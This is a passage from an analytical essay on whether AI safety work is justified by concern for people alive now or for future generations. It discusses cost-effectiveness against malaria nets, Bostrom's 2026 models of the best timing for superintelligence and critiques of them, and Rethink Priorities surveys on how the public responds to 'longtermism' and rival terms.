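Lewis also pointed out that if only people alive today count, preventing a catastrophe is worth less the later it would come, because some of them will have died by then and the rest will be older. An average person would lose 32 years of life in a catastrophe tomorrow, but only about 12 in one twenty years from now. A commenter raised the same objection to Lifland's estimates, which treat a death at any point in the century as equally bad. Counting years of life also makes bed nets look better, because malaria kills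 mostly children under five, who have most of their lives ahead of them.

The objection is weaker on other person-affecting views. Some of them count everyone who will exist whatever we do, including people born after the donation. Lewis gives the example of a bomb with a timer set for a thousand years, which would harm the people it kills even though none of them is alive when someone plants it. For AI, forecasts made since 2022 have moved to earlier dates, which also weakens the objection because fewer people alive today would die of other causes first.

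### Justifying the choice to one person

Lifland and Lewis both add up small benefits across billions of people, which some moral theories forbid. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author wrote an argument for malaria nets based on one of them, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities published. On this theory, an act is wrong if you can't justify it to each person it affects, and people can't pool their minor complaints into one big complaint.

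In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician named Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. You can free him only by cutting the broadcast for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks you must free him, however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

Fischer and his co-author extend this to risks. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. You can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 saves two lives in expectation and helping Amy saves half a life, but they think a contractualist should probably help Amy, because her claim is so much stronger than anyone else's. Providing bed nets is like helping Amy because it noticeably reduces some children's risk of death, while work on existential risk lowers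 everyone's risk by a tiny amount.

On Lifland's figures, a donor who gives $5,500 to AI safety saves about 15 lives in expectation, while the same sum spent on malaria nets saves one. But the AI donation lowers each person's risk of dying by only about two in a billion. At about $6 a net, $5,500 buys around 900 nets, so each net has roughly a one in 900 chance of preventing a death.

Rethink Priorities concedes that AI work would be the better choice even on this theory if the risk were high enough and people could reduce it enough, but Fischer and his co-author doubt that most people hold such estimates. By Lifland's figures, his whole $3 billion programme would lower everyone's risk by one in a thousand, about as much as a bed net lowers the risk of the person using it. A very large funder could therefore justify the programme to a child at risk of malaria, but a small donor who paid for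 a millionth of it could not. It seems strange that a million donors would each have to choose nets when a single donor with all their money could choose AI safety.

A reader raised a different problem for the argument. If a rare disease is certain to kill Mary, and curing her costs $1 billion, her claim is stronger than that of any child who might catch malaria. Contractualism therefore seems to require spending the billion on Mary, which would be a terrible way to allocate aid. But Fischer only wanted to show that anyone who gives theories of this kind some weight probably shouldn't put all their money into existential risk.

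### The sum with 2026 figures

Prices have changed on both sides since 2022. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for malaria nets. The next donation may save slightly fewer lives per dollar. According to *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell now expects to grant close to $1 billion in a year and has lowered its minimum standard for a grant from eight times its benchmark to six. A grant that just meets the new standard does a quarter less good per dollar than one that just met the old one, though most of what GiveWell funds is well above either.

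Spending on AI safety has grown much faster. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists about $566 million in grants for 2025, and its forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting. More than half of that comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

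Suppose funders doubled the 2026 total and kept it there for ten years, at an extra cost of $18.5 billion. The table gives the cost per life for several levels of risk, from Ord's 10% and the 5% survey median down to the deliberately low 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill used. The last column gives the share of the risk that the money would have to remove to match a charity that saves a life for $4,500.

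| Risk that AI kills everyone | Cost per life if 10% of the risk goes | If 1% goes | If 0.1% goes | Share needed to match charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $230 | $2,300 | $23,000 | 0.5% |
| 5% | $460 | $4,600 | $46,000 | 1% |
| 1% | $2,300 | $23,000 | $230,000 | 5% |
| 0.1% | $23,000 | $230,000 | $2.3 million | 51% |

If Wiblin's old rule still held, and a doubling removed 1% of the risk, AI safety would cost about half as much per life saved as a good charity at a 10% risk and about the same at 5%. The twelvefold advantage Lifland found for AI safety would have almost disappeared, mainly because a doubling now costs 185 times as much as it did in 2017. The comparison is probably a little worse for AI safety than this, since the 10% and 5% estimates include catastrophes that many people would survive. The ten-year period is also arbitrary, and paying for thirty years, as Lifland assumed,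 would triple every cost in the table.

New donations could raise the cost further. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the chief executive suggests that if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, the new wealth could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field's budget would roughly triple, and under the doubling rule so would the cost of saving one more life. Some of the money would presumably go to global health, making additional donations there less effective too.

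For anyone who puts the risk from AI at a few per cent or more, whether concern for people now alive is enough depends on how much of that risk money can remove. The number of people alive is known, and GiveWell's figures for the cost of saving a life vary by less than a factor of two. But to remove 1% of the risk, Greaves and MacAskill allowed $1 billion, Lifland $3 billion and Lewis, for all extinction risks together, $100 billion. At a 10% risk, those guesses imply costs of $125, $375 and about $12,500 per life, so AI work saves lives for less money than bed nets on the first two guesses but not on the third. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1% or lower, the level of risk settles the matter, because they could prefer AI work only if they believed that doubling the budget could remove at least half the danger.

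The best choice for a worker can differ from the best choice for a donor. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time, not money, is the main limit on its own work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. Suppose a graduate could otherwise give $20,000 a year to global health and save four or five lives a year. If 10,000 people working for ten years removed 1% of a 10% risk, each would save an average of 80 people now alive per year, though their funders would deserve some of the credit. If they removed only 0.01% of it, each would save fewer than one per year, and the graduate would do more good by donating.

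## Where the two reasons call for different actions

People who work on AI risk to protect future generations may favour different actions from those who do it to protect people alive now. Alexander thought this rarely happened. The two exceptions he named in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* were projects that raise economic growth very slightly, which adds up over centuries, and slow efforts to improve society's values. He rarely saw longtermists work on either unless it also had nearer benefits. Most of them expected AI to end or transform civilisation within a hundred years, so they planned for the same century as everyone else.

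Commenters under his post suggested several more exceptions, and some of them matter a good deal for AI.

### Refuges and recovery plans

A refuge could let 10,000 people survive a catastrophe that killed everyone else, and later rebuild civilisation. If only present lives count, it would save about one person in 800,000. A longtermist would think it had saved almost everything, because the survivors could have descendants for millions of years. One commenter concluded that bunkers and plans for rebuilding don't make much sense without concern for the long-term future.

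Another commenter pointed out that if only present lives count, raising a disaster's death toll from 80% to 81% of humanity is as bad as raising it from 99% to 100%, because each adds about 80 million deaths. This affects which dangers to prioritize as well as how to prepare for them. A 10% chance of a war that kills half of humanity means as many expected deaths among people alive today as a 5% chance of extinction. A third commenter therefore thought that people who don't share the longtermist view should give more attention to pandemics, climate change and perhaps nuclear war, relative to AI.

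Some recovery work can be justified without longtermism. According to one reply, research on how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear winter, like that done by the nonprofit ALLFED, is highly cost-effective even in the short term. Emergency food could keep billions of people alive, far more than a sealed refuge could hold.

AI safety work seldom requires a choice between protecting most people and protecting a few survivors. A refuge would be a poor defence against a superintelligent system that had a reason to find the people in it.

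### Bad futures that humanity survives

The two reasons differ more over catastrophes that don't kill everyone, such as MacAskill's example of people using aligned AI to make bad values permanent. Neither this "value lock-in" nor the concentration of power has to kill anyone, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists both as challenges separate from an AI takeover.

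But people alive today would still have to live under such a regime. In the LessWrong discussion of a 2026 paper by Bostrom, one commenter argued that if the powerful align AI to themselves, they could keep everyone else in inescapable servitude, which might be worse than death. If the same AI extended people's lives, they could suffer for centuries. A person-affecting view that counts misery as well as death therefore gives a strong reason to prevent a cruel dictatorship, but much less reason to prevent a dictatorship that treats everyone now alive decently and guarantees that their descendants will live badly.

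Some possible harms would fall entirely on beings who don't exist yet. Commenters mentioned computer simulations that contain suffering minds, and settlers who spread wild animal suffering to other planets. The present-lives argument gives no reason to prevent these harms, but a longtermist might consider them the worst outcome of all.

The two reasons can even call for opposite actions. One commenter noted that someone who expects the long-run future to contain more suffering than happiness has a longtermist reason not to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. The present-lives argument is still a reason to prevent it. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that such a longtermist could still work on making the future less bad.

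### Safety for a lifetime or for good

The two reasons differ on how long safety has to last, a question one commenter thought had received surprisingly little attention. Longtermists need existential risk to fall to a very low level and stay there, a condition they call existential security. Thorstad calculates that if the risk instead stays at 20% per century, surviving this century secures only about four more centuries on average. For someone who cares only about people now alive, the risk only has to stay low until those people have died of other causes.

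Suppose a treaty holds back dangerous AI for 80 years and then collapses. It would have protected nearly everyone alive when it was signed. A longtermist would value the 80 years mainly if people had used them to make AI safe, or to build institutions that could keep the peace afterwards.

Another commenter imagined an AI that would almost certainly be wonderful but had a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone, which waiting a century would reduce to one in a quadrillion. The commenter thought a longtermist would wait, while someone focused on the near term would switch it on now because people alive today would otherwise miss the benefits. The probabilities are fanciful, as the commenter admitted, but the biggest practical difference between the two reasons is how long they justify waiting.

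### How fast to build AI

MacAskill anticipated this in his 2022 reply to Alexander. He worried that if advocates convinced people who weren't longtermists that AI was enormously important, some would realise how much aligned AI could give them personally, perhaps even "a digital immortality of bliss". They would decide that the danger was small by comparison and want to build AI faster. He thought this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

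Bostrom discussed whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence as early as 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2026 he examined the argument for speed in detail, and that argument doesn't require the danger to be small.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He objects to the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually without some great advance in medicine. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

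His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

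(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success would give people only 20 more years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk falls to 33%.

The general condition also allows for life to get better or worse:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40 in the example) and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). Quality of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If life afterwards is twice as good, the break-even risk rises from 97% to 98.6% in the long-life case, and from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case.

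These thresholds are far above most estimates of the danger. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Even at that risk, an immediate launch would give the average person 700 expected years in the simple model, compared with 40 if nobody ever launched.

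### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom then asks how long people should wait while researchers make AI safer. He assumes that safety work removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk each year. Waiting lowers the chance of disaster, but some people die in the meantime who would have lived to benefit. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

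where *p*₀ is the risk at the start and *r* is the rate at which it declines. If the result is negative, the best time to launch is immediately.

For example, if the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about two percentage points. But in the model, 2.5% of people also die each year, and four-fifths of them, or 2% of all people, would have benefited from an immediate launch. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year lowers it by five points, while only about 1.25% of people die who would have benefited from an immediate launch. The best delay is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%.

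The table gives the best delay for several combinations of risk and progress. The last two columns discount future years at 3% a year, and the final one also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good.

| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in risk | Life expectancy alone | With 3% discount | With discount and better life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none |
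| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years | none |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years | 27 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

When safety progress is very fast, only a short wait is justified because the work is soon done. When progress is very slow, a short wait or none can also be best, because people would die during the wait while the risk hardly changed. The longest delays are justified when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

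Discounting usually favours waiting because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries away. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years of life a person could expect after a successful launch are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 they could expect without a launch are worth about 18. This lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never from 97% to 44%, which is below Irving's estimate. If life would be better after the launch, that favours launching sooner. If it would be good enough, discounting also favours launching sooner, because people who discount the future want the better life quickly.

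Bostrom also allows for people who value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. This adjustment lengthens most of the delays slightly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay becomes 8.4 years, with discounting and a better life included. The risk at launch would still be about 21%.

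The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Its constant 2.5% death rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of humanity. The real rate is lower because most people now alive won't die for decades. With a rate close to the real one, the best delay in the 20% example is roughly ten years rather than eight months. This correction doesn't affect the break-even risk for launching now rather than never, but it makes concern for living people much more compatible with a substantial pause.

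### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's later models divide the wait into the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the time between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their research. In the main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, and more slowly after that.

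On these assumptions, a pause of about 16 months would remove nearly half the risk that remained when AGI arrived. Five years of earlier work, reducing risk by 5% a year, would remove less than a quarter. He summarizes the resulting advice as "Swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach AGI quickly and then be prepared to slow down before deploying it.

In one of the model's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20%. If nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best pause afterwards is about nine months. If developers can speed up, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 16 months, which makes the launch 3.7 years earlier than it would be at the normal pace. If the risk today is 80%, the best plan is not to speed up, and to pause for a little over two years.

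This advice depends heavily on a burst of progress after AGI arrives, which is assumed rather than measured. It also requires that someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause would have the leading developer give up some of its lead to take extra precautions, but he notes that current leads are only a few months. If competition forces developers to deploy as soon as they can, the pause never happens, and going faster beforehand makes the danger arrive sooner.

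Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong, including a moratorium that comes too early and discredits later ones, research that moves to military programmes or less careful countries, and a temporary halt that becomes permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) makes the last point more strongly, arguing that a pause would probably frighten investors and end the current boom, which would be hard to restart. The writer considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. A longtermist could share some of this worry, since a permanent ban might also prevent much of the future's value, but would accept a far longer delay to make superintelligence safe.

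### What the model leaves out

In Bostrom's 2003 work on astronomical waste, cutting existential risk by one percentage point justified a delay of more than ten million years. In the basic 2026 model, with a 20% risk, the same reduction justifies a delay of about six months, or nearly two years at real death rates. The 2003 delay is so much longer because that argument counts everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 model counts only people who are alive now and may die while they wait.

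Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for another paper, and in the introduction to the LessWrong version he adds that he might never write it. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds with moral status. He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said it could be "highly misleading" to describe a 97% risk as acceptable. The figure shows only that launching would increase life expectancy under the simplest model's assumptions. He also said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, though it might be one part of a more complicated view.

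The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction of Bostrom's paper to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then disown them, and that Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to write this paper before the one about future generations. The restriction seems reasonable in itself, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold. Bostrom also repeats it at the start of his conclusion, but a few lines later he calls surgery the appropriate comparison without qualifying the sentence. One LessWrong commenter complained about such wording, which a policymaker could easily come across out of context.

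### What living people want

Many of the replies accept, at least for the sake of argument, that only people now alive count, but dispute Bostrom's account of what is good for them. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would take anything like the gambles in the tables. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1%.

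He also objects that the paper never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he suggests that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The omission seriously weakens the surgery comparison, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. When another critic raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who makes it. That is true, but it doesn't justify a company making the decision for everyone else.

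In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that existing people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which a count of healthy years leaves out. Bostrom replied that concern for children, which favours waiting, is roughly offset by concern for elderly parents, which favours hurrying. He thought the desire for humanity to survive belonged in the analysis he had postponed.

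The reply about parents is reasonable but limited, and the second reply is a large concession. If people alive today want humanity to continue, extinction would frustrate that desire, and a person-affecting view can count this without giving any weight to people who don't exist yet.

Another commenter tested how much difference such a concern would make. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for people who care only about their own lifespan is eight months, which gives them 1,120 expected years. If they would give up 10% of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. It would mostly hurt the old and the sick, who might die before the launch and who, as Bostrom points out, have the most to gain from an early one.

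A different commenter challenged Bostrom using one of his own footnotes, which says that the risk can also mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These points are fair, but they also show that life expectancy isn't enough to settle whether a gamble is permissible.

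### Who would live longer

In the model, everyone gets the same long life if the launch succeeds. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires did. The average remaining life would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to roughly one in 80,000.

A less extreme case, in which a tenth of humanity got 1,400 years and everyone else got nothing extra, is more troubling. The average would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77%. Taking that risk would expose nine out of ten people to a 77% chance of death for no benefit. A theory like Scanlon's, which requires an act to be justifiable to each person it affects, would surely forbid that, even though it raised the average.

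Even if AI remained under control, it might not extend lives, but the argument for launching can hold even when life extension is unlikely. With a 10% risk of extinction and no discounting, launching increases life expectancy if there is more than about a one-in-300 chance that success brings 1,400-year lives. At a 3% discount rate, the required chance rises to about 14%. Critics of longtermism often complain that it lets a small chance of an enormous future outweigh everything else, and the present-lives argument has the same problem once lives can be 1,400 years long.

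Several commenters thought the better objection was that ordinary medical research, or AI less capable than superintelligence, might slow ageing. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best pause would lengthen from 16 months to more than six years if death rates collapsed when AGI arrived. But, as one commenter complained, he doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is. If medicine had a 50% chance of providing 1,400-year lives without superintelligence, the break-even risk for launching now rather than never would fall from 97% to about 49%.

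Another commenter observed that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. This is a powerful objection, but it relies on the future-value argument, because the people who would have lost most from those gambles, including everyone alive today, had not yet been born.

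### When the present-lives argument supports caution

Concern for living people favours a slower approach if the risk is high and waiting would actually reduce it. It also favours a slower approach if the likely benefit is a few extra decades of life rather than centuries, if only a minority would receive it, or if people might get it without superintelligence. Discounting future benefits has a similar effect unless life after the launch would be much better. A person who thinks it is wrong to impose a large risk of death on people without their consent can reject the gamble regardless of the average outcome.

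None of these assumptions is strange, and many people who work on AI risk hold several of them. But someone who leads with the present-lives argument relies on them, while a longtermist can favour caution without them. MacAskill was right that a listener who accepts the danger but cares only about people alive today might reasonably want AI development to go faster.

The disagreement is about delay, though, and much AI safety work doesn't delay anything. If developers are going to launch superintelligence anyway, and success would mean 1,400-year lives, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point adds 14 years to the life expectancy of each person now alive. With an ordinary lifespan, it adds about five months. So the assumption of very long lives, which makes delay worse for people now alive, also makes safety research about 35 times more valuable to them.

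## How people respond to longtermism and rival terms

Much AI safety work is worth doing for either reason, so an advocate can often choose which one to give. In 2022 most people based that choice on what they had seen in courses and on social media. MacAskill was unusual in citing message tests, which Rethink Priorities had run. He took them to show that educated members of the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk, and less well to AI risk. These were the three messages that did best:

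- COVID-19 showed how much damage an unforeseen event can do, so people must prepare for pandemics and for other risks to humanity's long-term future.
- The risk from any one threat may be small in a given year, but the odds that your children or grandchildren will face one are "uncomfortably high".
- It is important to secure a good future for our grandchildren, and for their descendants too.

A commenter replied to MacAskill that the same list supported the other side. The commenter argued that the first two messages were mostly about risk, and that even the third appealed to people partly because it hinted at danger. Both readings are defensible because the messages mix the two ideas. None of the messages appeals to concern for people a million years from now or suggests that the reader might die.

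MacAskill also reported that "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk" as names. The first stresses disaster and the second stresses time, so the result doesn't favour either side. It may only mean that people find the word "existential" confusing.

The evidence on AI was weaker still. Rethink Priorities had asked people how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, but it hadn't tested a message about AI. AI came last, though MacAskill himself didn't think this showed very much. All of this happened before ChatGPT was released.

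The commenter asked where to find the data, which Rethink Priorities doesn't seem to have published. In a later funding proposal on Manifund, *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, its survey team listed the tests MacAskill had discussed among its past projects. The team said that more than 80% of those projects were private commissions, whose results it usually couldn't share. It is hard to give MacAskill's summary much weight without knowing which messages did worse, the sample sizes or how large the differences were.

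### The 2024 tests

The proposal was for a set of public experiments, which Open Philanthropy and donors on Manifund paid for. Rethink Priorities reported the first three in November 2024. One compared wordings for individual causes, and the other two compared longtermism with rival terms.

In the American study of rival ideas, Rethink Priorities randomly split about 2,100 adults into three groups of roughly 700. One group saw only names, such as "longtermism" or "existential security", another saw only descriptions, and the third saw both. They rated what they saw on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". People who saw descriptions rated only five of the nine items. Comparing the groups can separate dislike of a word from dislike of the idea behind it. If people objected only to the word "longtermism", they should have given a higher rating to a description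 that left it out.

Longtermism did badly in all three groups. Most of the other ideas got much better ratings once people saw a description, because people tend to give a neutral answer when they see only an unfamiliar name. People also chose longtermism most often as their least favourite item and least often as their favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in every group. When people saw only the names, it came just below "effective giving" and "high impact giving", whose meanings are much easier to guess.

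In the other study, about 1,200 British adults rated seven ideas and causes, each presented with its name and a description. The full descriptions appear in *Would UK respondents like “effective giving” or “AI safety” more?*, a prediction market that the researchers set up before they published the results. The table paraphrases the descriptions of the four items whose average ratings are public.

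| Item | What respondents read about it | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Research and regulation to make sure advanced AI is safe | 6.00 |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | A field that tries to lower the risks from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology | 5.95 |
| Effective giving | A movement that uses evidence to find where donations do the most good | 5.65 |
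| Longtermism | The view that improving the future, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away, is a key moral priority | 4.75 |

Pandemic preparedness scored about as well as the top two. Effective altruism and action on climate change scored close to effective giving. Longtermism scored well below all the others, but its 4.75 is still above the scale's midpoint of 4, so the average respondent mildly liked it.

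Differences between averages on a seven-point scale are hard to interpret. A gap of 1.25 points would be small if people used the whole scale and large if nearly everyone answered 5 or 6. David Moss, who manages the survey team, therefore pointed readers to the probability of superiority, which estimates how likely a person is to rate one item above another. A value of 50% means that neither item has an advantage. The probability of rating AI safety higher was about 78% against longtermism, 61% against effective giving, and about 51% against global catastrophic risk reduction.

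The 78% measures how consistently people favoured AI safety, but not how strongly. Someone who gave AI safety a 5 and longtermism a 4 counts the same as someone who gave them a 7 and a 1. The usual formula also counts a tie as half a win. If 66 people in 100 preferred AI safety, 10 preferred longtermism and 24 rated them equally, the result would be 66 + 12, or 78%.

The British respondents most wanted to learn about global catastrophic risk reduction, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last. Younger people in both countries were somewhat warmer towards longtermism, though it still did poorly among them. An earlier survey, which Rethink Priorities ran for the organisation SoGive, fits this pattern. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports that older respondents were more likely to say that improving present lives was always better, no matter how many future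 lives they could improve instead.

### Whether anyone saw it coming

Rethink Priorities opened six markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions. Traders gave their favourites a 62% to 72% chance of winning. At those odds, about four of the six favourites should have won, but only two did. Traders correctly expected "existential risk reduction" to beat "longtermism", and "global catastrophic risk reduction" to beat "existential security".

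They wrongly expected effective giving to beat both AI safety and pandemic preparedness, and effective altruism to beat global catastrophic risk reduction. They also thought the British public would be keener to learn about pandemic preparedness than about AI safety. One trader who bet against AI safety thought the description sounded like "pumping more money into AI".

Six related questions are too few to measure anyone's skill, and Rethink Priorities had chosen only questions where it already knew the difference was statistically significant. But the traders' mistakes fit MacAskill's warning that it's easy to misjudge a message without testing it. They are also a reason to be careful with his own guess that moderate longtermism would win people over more easily.

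### What the ratings can't settle

The ratings seem to support Nanda and Alexander, who wanted advocates to put the danger first. They are much stronger evidence against using the word "longtermism" than against the future-value argument. Rethink Priorities tested only one description of each idea and warned that the results might change with different ones. The description of longtermism was abstract and explicitly placed the benefits hundreds or thousands of years away, while the highest-rated alternatives named pandemics, nuclear war or AI. Moss suggested several possible reasons for the gap, including that longtermism sounds like an ideology and that people prefer concrete threats, but the studies couldn't determine which were responsible.

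The description of AI safety also didn't contain Nanda's argument. It described research and regulation to make AI safe, which is hard to oppose, and didn't mention that AI might kill anyone. A person could give it a 7 while thinking only of fraud or faulty software. Global catastrophic risk reduction is just as ambiguous, because someone might want to protect civilisation for the sake of people alive now, their descendants, or both.

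Each respondent also rated several items side by side. This saves money because each person supplies several answers, but it encourages comparison, so longtermism may look worse next to nuclear war than it would by itself. Moss said that researchers who want to estimate how many people would be interested in one idea rather than another should show each person only one of them. The samples were large enough to detect only fairly big differences, but the gap between longtermism and the rest was big.

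The 2022 and 2024 results don't necessarily conflict, because people can like a message about their grandchildren and still dislike "longtermism" as the name of a philosophy. An advocate can therefore make the argument without using the word. Rethink Priorities wrote that some longtermist messages might still do better than messages about catastrophe, since its earlier work had found large differences between individual messages.

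These ratings are also poor evidence about who would donate or change careers, because people can like an idea without acting on it. *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2023) came a little closer to measuring behaviour. Over six studies with 4,878 participants, the researchers developed seven statements that measure how far someone accepts longtermism. One statement, which calls improving the long-run future a key moral priority today, is nearly the same as the description that did so badly in 2024. People who agreed more with the statements were more worried about extinction and more supportive of policies to protect future generations. The scale also predicted intentions related to longtermism, such as giving money or time. But these are correlations with stated intentions, and they don't show that persuading someone of longtermism would make them give. The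 samples also leaned left, with 193 Democrats and 68 Republicans in the first study.

### The follow-up studies

Rethink Priorities promised to test many more wordings, and to try realistic advertisements that ask people to join a mailing list. The main public follow-up so far, *Framing EA* (Prasad and Moss, 2025), is about effective altruism. It reported that among 1,453 American adults, taglines containing "doing good better", the title of MacAskill's first book, drew less support and curiosity than the others. A second experiment with 1,006 people changed only that phrase, to "doing the most good", and confirmed the result.

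In a comment on the post, David Manheim asked whether short-term approval was the right thing to optimise, since a popular phrase might teach people the wrong idea. He already disliked "the most good" as a goal. Moss agreed that appeal isn't everything, but saw no general reason to expect the more appealing phrase to attract less committed people. The concern about commitment resembles MacAskill's worry about recruits who arrive for the wrong reason. Nobody in the exchange had data on what happens to people after their initial response.

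In March 2025 the team had a draft on people's own explanations for liking or disliking each term, which might show why longtermism did so badly. According to its latest update on Manifund, the team was still developing the studies most relevant to AI. These experiments would probably compare messages about AI with messages about effective altruism in general, but wouldn't necessarily compare two reasons for working on AI.

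### Whether future people count

The label is unpopular, but people respond better to the moral claim that future people matter. In research for MacAskill's book, 403 college-educated Americans read a passage on the importance of future generations and then rated their agreement with statements out of seven. Average agreement was 5.79 for the claim that people in the distant future matter as much as people today, and 4.25 for accepting taxes five percentage points higher to help only future generations. Critics pointed out that people tend to agree with any pleasant statement, particularly just after reading an argument for it.

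The future-value argument also assumes that it's better for more happy people to exist, and this premise had less support. The same respondents compared two civilisations that lasted a million years, one with ten billion people in every generation and the other with one billion, all equally happy. They leaned slightly towards the smaller one. Many cited overcrowding or scarce resources, although the question had ruled out such problems, so some were rejecting the scenario rather than the premise.

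Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, barely above the midpoint. Still, about 78% of them thought human extinction would be bad, and they felt strongly that humanity should prevent it.

### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

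Schubert and colleagues then turned Parfit's thought experiment into a survey of 1,251 British participants. One group of 257 compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. (Parfit used 99%, but the researchers chose 80% to make recovery seem plausible.) Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who chose the second was treating extinction as uniquely bad, much worse than the extra deaths alone would make it.

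Parfit expected most people to disagree with him, and they did. Only 23% chose the second difference. To find out why, the researchers randomly gave other participants one of four altered versions:

- The victims were zebras instead of people.
- The catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them.
- A reminder told participants to consider the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from the smaller disaster but not from extinction.
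- Humanity, if it survived, would go on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

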